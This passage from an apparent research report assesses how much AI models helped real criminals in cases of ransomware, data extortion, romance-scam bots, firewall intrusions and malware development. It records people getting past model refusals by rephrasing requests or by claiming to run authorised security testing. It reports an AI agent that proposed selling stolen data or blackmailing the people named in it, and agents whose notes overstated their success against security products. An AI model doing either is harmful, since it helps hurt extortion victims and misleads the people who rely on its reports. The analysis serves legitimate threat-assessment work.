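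Hayashi made the program in March 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and OpenAI had just released GPT-4 to paying customers, so free tools were mostly a step below the frontier. A small model on a home computer could probably give the same help today, and a user of a version modified to refuse less would not have to rephrase requests.

Four people in China also used ChatGPT for ransomware in 2023. All were former cybersecurity engineers with qualifications in the field, according to Pandaily's *Hangzhou Cracks Major Ransomware Case*. They admitted writing the ransomware, improving it with ChatGPT and breaking into victims' systems, Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post*. They extorted more than 330,000 yuan (about $46,000) in cryptocurrency from companies. A Hangzhou court sentenced them to between three and seven and a half years, according to ChainCatcher's *A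 digital currency extortion case in Hangzhou is being heard* (2025). People with their skills would almost certainly have managed without a chatbot, though they might have spent longer on the code.

### A seller who apparently couldn't build the product

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone in the UK who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller charged $400 for the ransomware, $800 for a kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a tool that hides programs from security software. Claude wrote the difficult parts. Anthropic's investigators, who could read the conversations, thought the seller could not write the encryption or fix faults alone.

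The word "appears" is justified, because someone who asks a model to do everything doesn't show what they could do themselves. A competent but lazy programmer might leave a similar record, although people's questions usually give some sign of what they know.

Without Claude, the seller would probably have had to hire a programmer or resell someone else's ransomware, so Claude may have helped the seller a lot. Any customers probably gained much less, because they could already rent ransomware from other suppliers. Anthropic reports the advertisements and prices but no sales or victims.

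Anthropic also found a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still left most of the programming to Claude. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people check files for malware, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Anthropic labels both cases "no-code malware", but Claude mainly saved this developer time, while it seems to have given the seller a new ability.

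Claude was among the best models for programming in the first half of 2025. Downloadable models have since outscored the models of that period on hacking tests, so one of them could probably do the seller's programming now. Anthropic banned the seller's account, but a ban wouldn't stop someone using a downloaded model.

### Reading the stolen files

In the report's most ambitious case, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped with the break-ins, picked out bank details and medical records from the stolen data, used victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a separate ransom note. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Claude Code also proposed other ways to make money from the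 data, such as selling it or blackmailing the people named in it.

Three months earlier, Carlini and colleagues had judged that using AI to read victims' files for tailored extortion was still too expensive. This criminal evidently thought it was worth the cost, but Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim paid. The ransom notes Anthropic published are simulations, so outsiders can't check how well Claude understood the files.

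The criminal gave the agent a list of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, so they were probably not a beginner. Gangs were stealing files and threatening to publish them years before such agents existed. Without the agent, this person might still have extorted some of the same organisations, but probably fewer in a month and with cruder demands.

Claude Code was near the frontier in mid-2025, but reading the files didn't require a model that good. EvilTokens already uses cheap models for similar work. The break-ins were harder, but Yu and colleagues' trial with penetration testers showed that cheap models can now help with those too.

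Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a similar case involving the DragonForce ransomware. During negotiations, the attacker produced a detailed analysis of the stolen data, including the personal information in it and the victim's legal risks. Sophos strongly suspects that a model wrote the analysis. A lawyer could have done the same work, but would have charged much more and might have gone to the police.

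### A bot for romance scammers

Anthropic also investigated a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams. It gave users access to several models for writing replies and improving profile pictures, and recommended Claude for emotionally intelligent messages. Most of the bot's own messages were in Chinese, while the targets were in countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea. Whoever built the bot had to know how to connect it to the models. Its users needed no technical skill, but they still had to find victims and collect the money.

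The bot had more than 10,000 users a month, but some may only have tried it or wanted an ordinary chatbot, so we can't tell from that figure how many used it to scam people successfully. Anthropic gives no number of victims.

How much the bot helped depends on which tools its users had before. Someone who relied on translation software could have gained a lot, because the bot could suggest what to say as well as translate it. The scam-compound workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed already used ChatGPT every day, so the bot would add little but convenience for people like them. Claude was a leading model at the time, but a cheap or downloadable model could probably write adequate replies now.

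### Six hundred firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes how AI helped an attacker with limited skill reach far more victims. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that protect company networks, in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through login pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no second login check, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help plan the attacks and write scripts, including some that sorted the stolen settings.

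Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* calls the attacker "low-skilled", while Amazon rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. They could run standard hacking tools but struggled to solve unexpected problems.

That weakness limited what the attacker could do after getting past the firewalls. In several organisations, the attacker stole the full set of network passwords and targeted the backups, which can be a step towards ransomware, though Amazon doesn't report any ransom. Attempts at anything beyond the simplest attacks mostly failed. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, and moved on to easier victims.

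The number of firewalls is weak evidence of uplift, because criminals automated password guessing long ago. The Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of household devices that way in 2016, so this attacker could probably have managed the first step with existing tools. Amazon's better evidence is the number and variety of custom scripts, which would normally suggest a team of developers. But the reconnaissance program among them failed in unusual conditions, and much of the work inside the networks relied on free hacking tools.

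Amazon doesn't name the models, so it's unclear whether they were at the frontier. Downloadable models had caught up by September with the best models of February 2026, if AISI's estimate of the lag is right. Fairly simple scripts like these probably didn't need the best model. A newer agent might also do some of the adapting that this attacker couldn't manage, as the agent in RAND's second study did on practice targets.

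### Help that a search engine could have given

AI played a much smaller part in an American case that led to two convictions. In February 2025 the brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter lost their jobs at a company that worked for the US government. According to the US Department of Justice, Muneeb deleted about 96 government databases that day. About a minute after deleting one of them, he asked an AI tool how to cover his tracks. In a court filing, the department said the brothers also used AI when they didn't know the right database commands.

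A search engine or almost any other chatbot could have answered the same questions, whether or not this one was at the frontier. The brothers depended far more on their access to the databases than on the chatbot. Their 2015 guilty pleas to hacking offences are unusually good evidence of what they could do without one. Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, and a jury convicted Sohaib in May.

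Japanese police have arrested several teenagers who allegedly used ChatGPT, and some had been programming for years. *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (Jiji Press, 2026) describes a boy arrested over the cancellation of 46,812 accounts at Bandai Channel. He had started programming in about the fourth grade and, according to police, found the weakness himself, then used ChatGPT to help write a program to exploit it.

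A 17-year-old from Osaka admitted a cyberattack on the operator of the Kaikatsu Club internet cafes. Police say he used a program he made with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million membership records (Adnkronos, *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator*, 2025). Police later arrested a second suspect, who denies some of the allegations. He had taught himself to program from about the third grade and once came third in a cybersecurity contest (Adnkronos, *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*, 2026).

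The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) describes three other teenagers, students aged 14 to 16, whom police suspect of fraudulently opening phone lines with Rakuten Mobile and reselling them for cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million (about $50,000). They used ChatGPT and their own sign-up program, but the scheme depended on more than 3 billion logins they had bought through Telegram.

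### Malware first taken for a team's work

VoidLink, a set of hacking tools for Linux systems, came from a much more capable developer. Check Point Research exposed it in January 2026. One person with deep security knowledge had built it with a commercial coding tool from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The developer set the goals and reviewed the work, while an AI agent drew up a detailed plan and wrote the code. The first working version was ready in about a week, and the code ran to more than 88,000 lines. Check Point at first thought that a team had spent months on it.

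Check Point Research says the project would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. The three teams existed only in the agent's plan, and the 30 weeks may come from the same plan, so the comparison doesn't measure how long people would have taken. A developer this skilled could probably have built something similar without AI, but more slowly and perhaps on a smaller scale.

The account names the coding tool but not the model behind it. Downloadable models have probably since caught up with the best models of late 2025, so a similar developer might now get the same result with one. A beginner would still lack the security knowledge that Check Point Research considers essential to the result.

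Nothing in the finished malware showed that AI had written it. Check Point Research found out only because the developer accidentally exposed the planning documents. Sophos made its discovery in May 2026 also by luck, when it found a device that an attacker had left running inside a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents, one of them using Claude Opus 4.5, were developing malware and testing it against security products. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

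Sophos estimates that the agents reduced weeks of work to days. The agents' notes described almost complete success against the security products, but the evidence didn't fully support this. Opus 4.5 was slightly behind the frontier by then, and a cheaper downloadable model can now do some of the same hacking tasks.

If the attacker had kept that device at home, Sophos might have seen only the finished malware, in which it found no evidence of AI. Security software on a victim's machine records what a program does there, but not how someone wrote it elsewhere. Sophos therefore thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

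Scripts are more likely to preserve traces of AI use, because investigators can often read the code as its author left it. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from a break-in in June 2026. It contained a placeholder server name, lots of unnecessary colour and a title ending in "FULLY FIXED". The script listed the users and computers on a network, which existing tools can also do. The attacker had already logged in with stolen credentials, so the model helped with one routine step in an otherwise familiar break-in. A below-frontier model could easily write such a script now, though the article doesn't identify which model the attacker used.

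### From one case to many

If the British seller really couldn't program, the case proves that someone without that skill can put AI-written ransomware on the market. It doesn't show what share of criminals could do the same, because nobody knows how many others tried and gave up.

The known cases are even less typical because companies tend to publish new or alarming ones rather than routine ones, such as a fraudster having a chatbot correct an email. In August 2025, Anthropic described ten cases, a small selection from the accounts it bans, and wrote that they "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour" across frontier models.

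As with Proofpoint's examples, careless people are also easier to catch. Police found Hayashi's program only because they searched his computer after he used a forged ID to get a SIM card, according to the Japanese magazine *Friday*. Amazon found the attacker's plans, scripts and victims' details on a server that anyone could access.

Court cases also take time. Hayashi's conviction came 19 months after he made the malware, and Sohaib Akhter's came 15 months after the databases disappeared. By the time of a conviction, the models available when the crime took place have usually fallen well behind the frontier. Convictions are therefore more useful for judging what models below the frontier can do now than what the latest ones can do.

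None of these offenders is reported to have used a reduced-refusal model. Hayashi rephrased his requests, the extortionist invented a cover story, and most of the others used ordinary commercial services. But AI companies can't see people using downloaded models, so such people are less likely to appear in published cases. Police who seize a computer could find both the model and a record of its use, so a court case would be one of the few ways to learn how much removing refusals helped a real offender.
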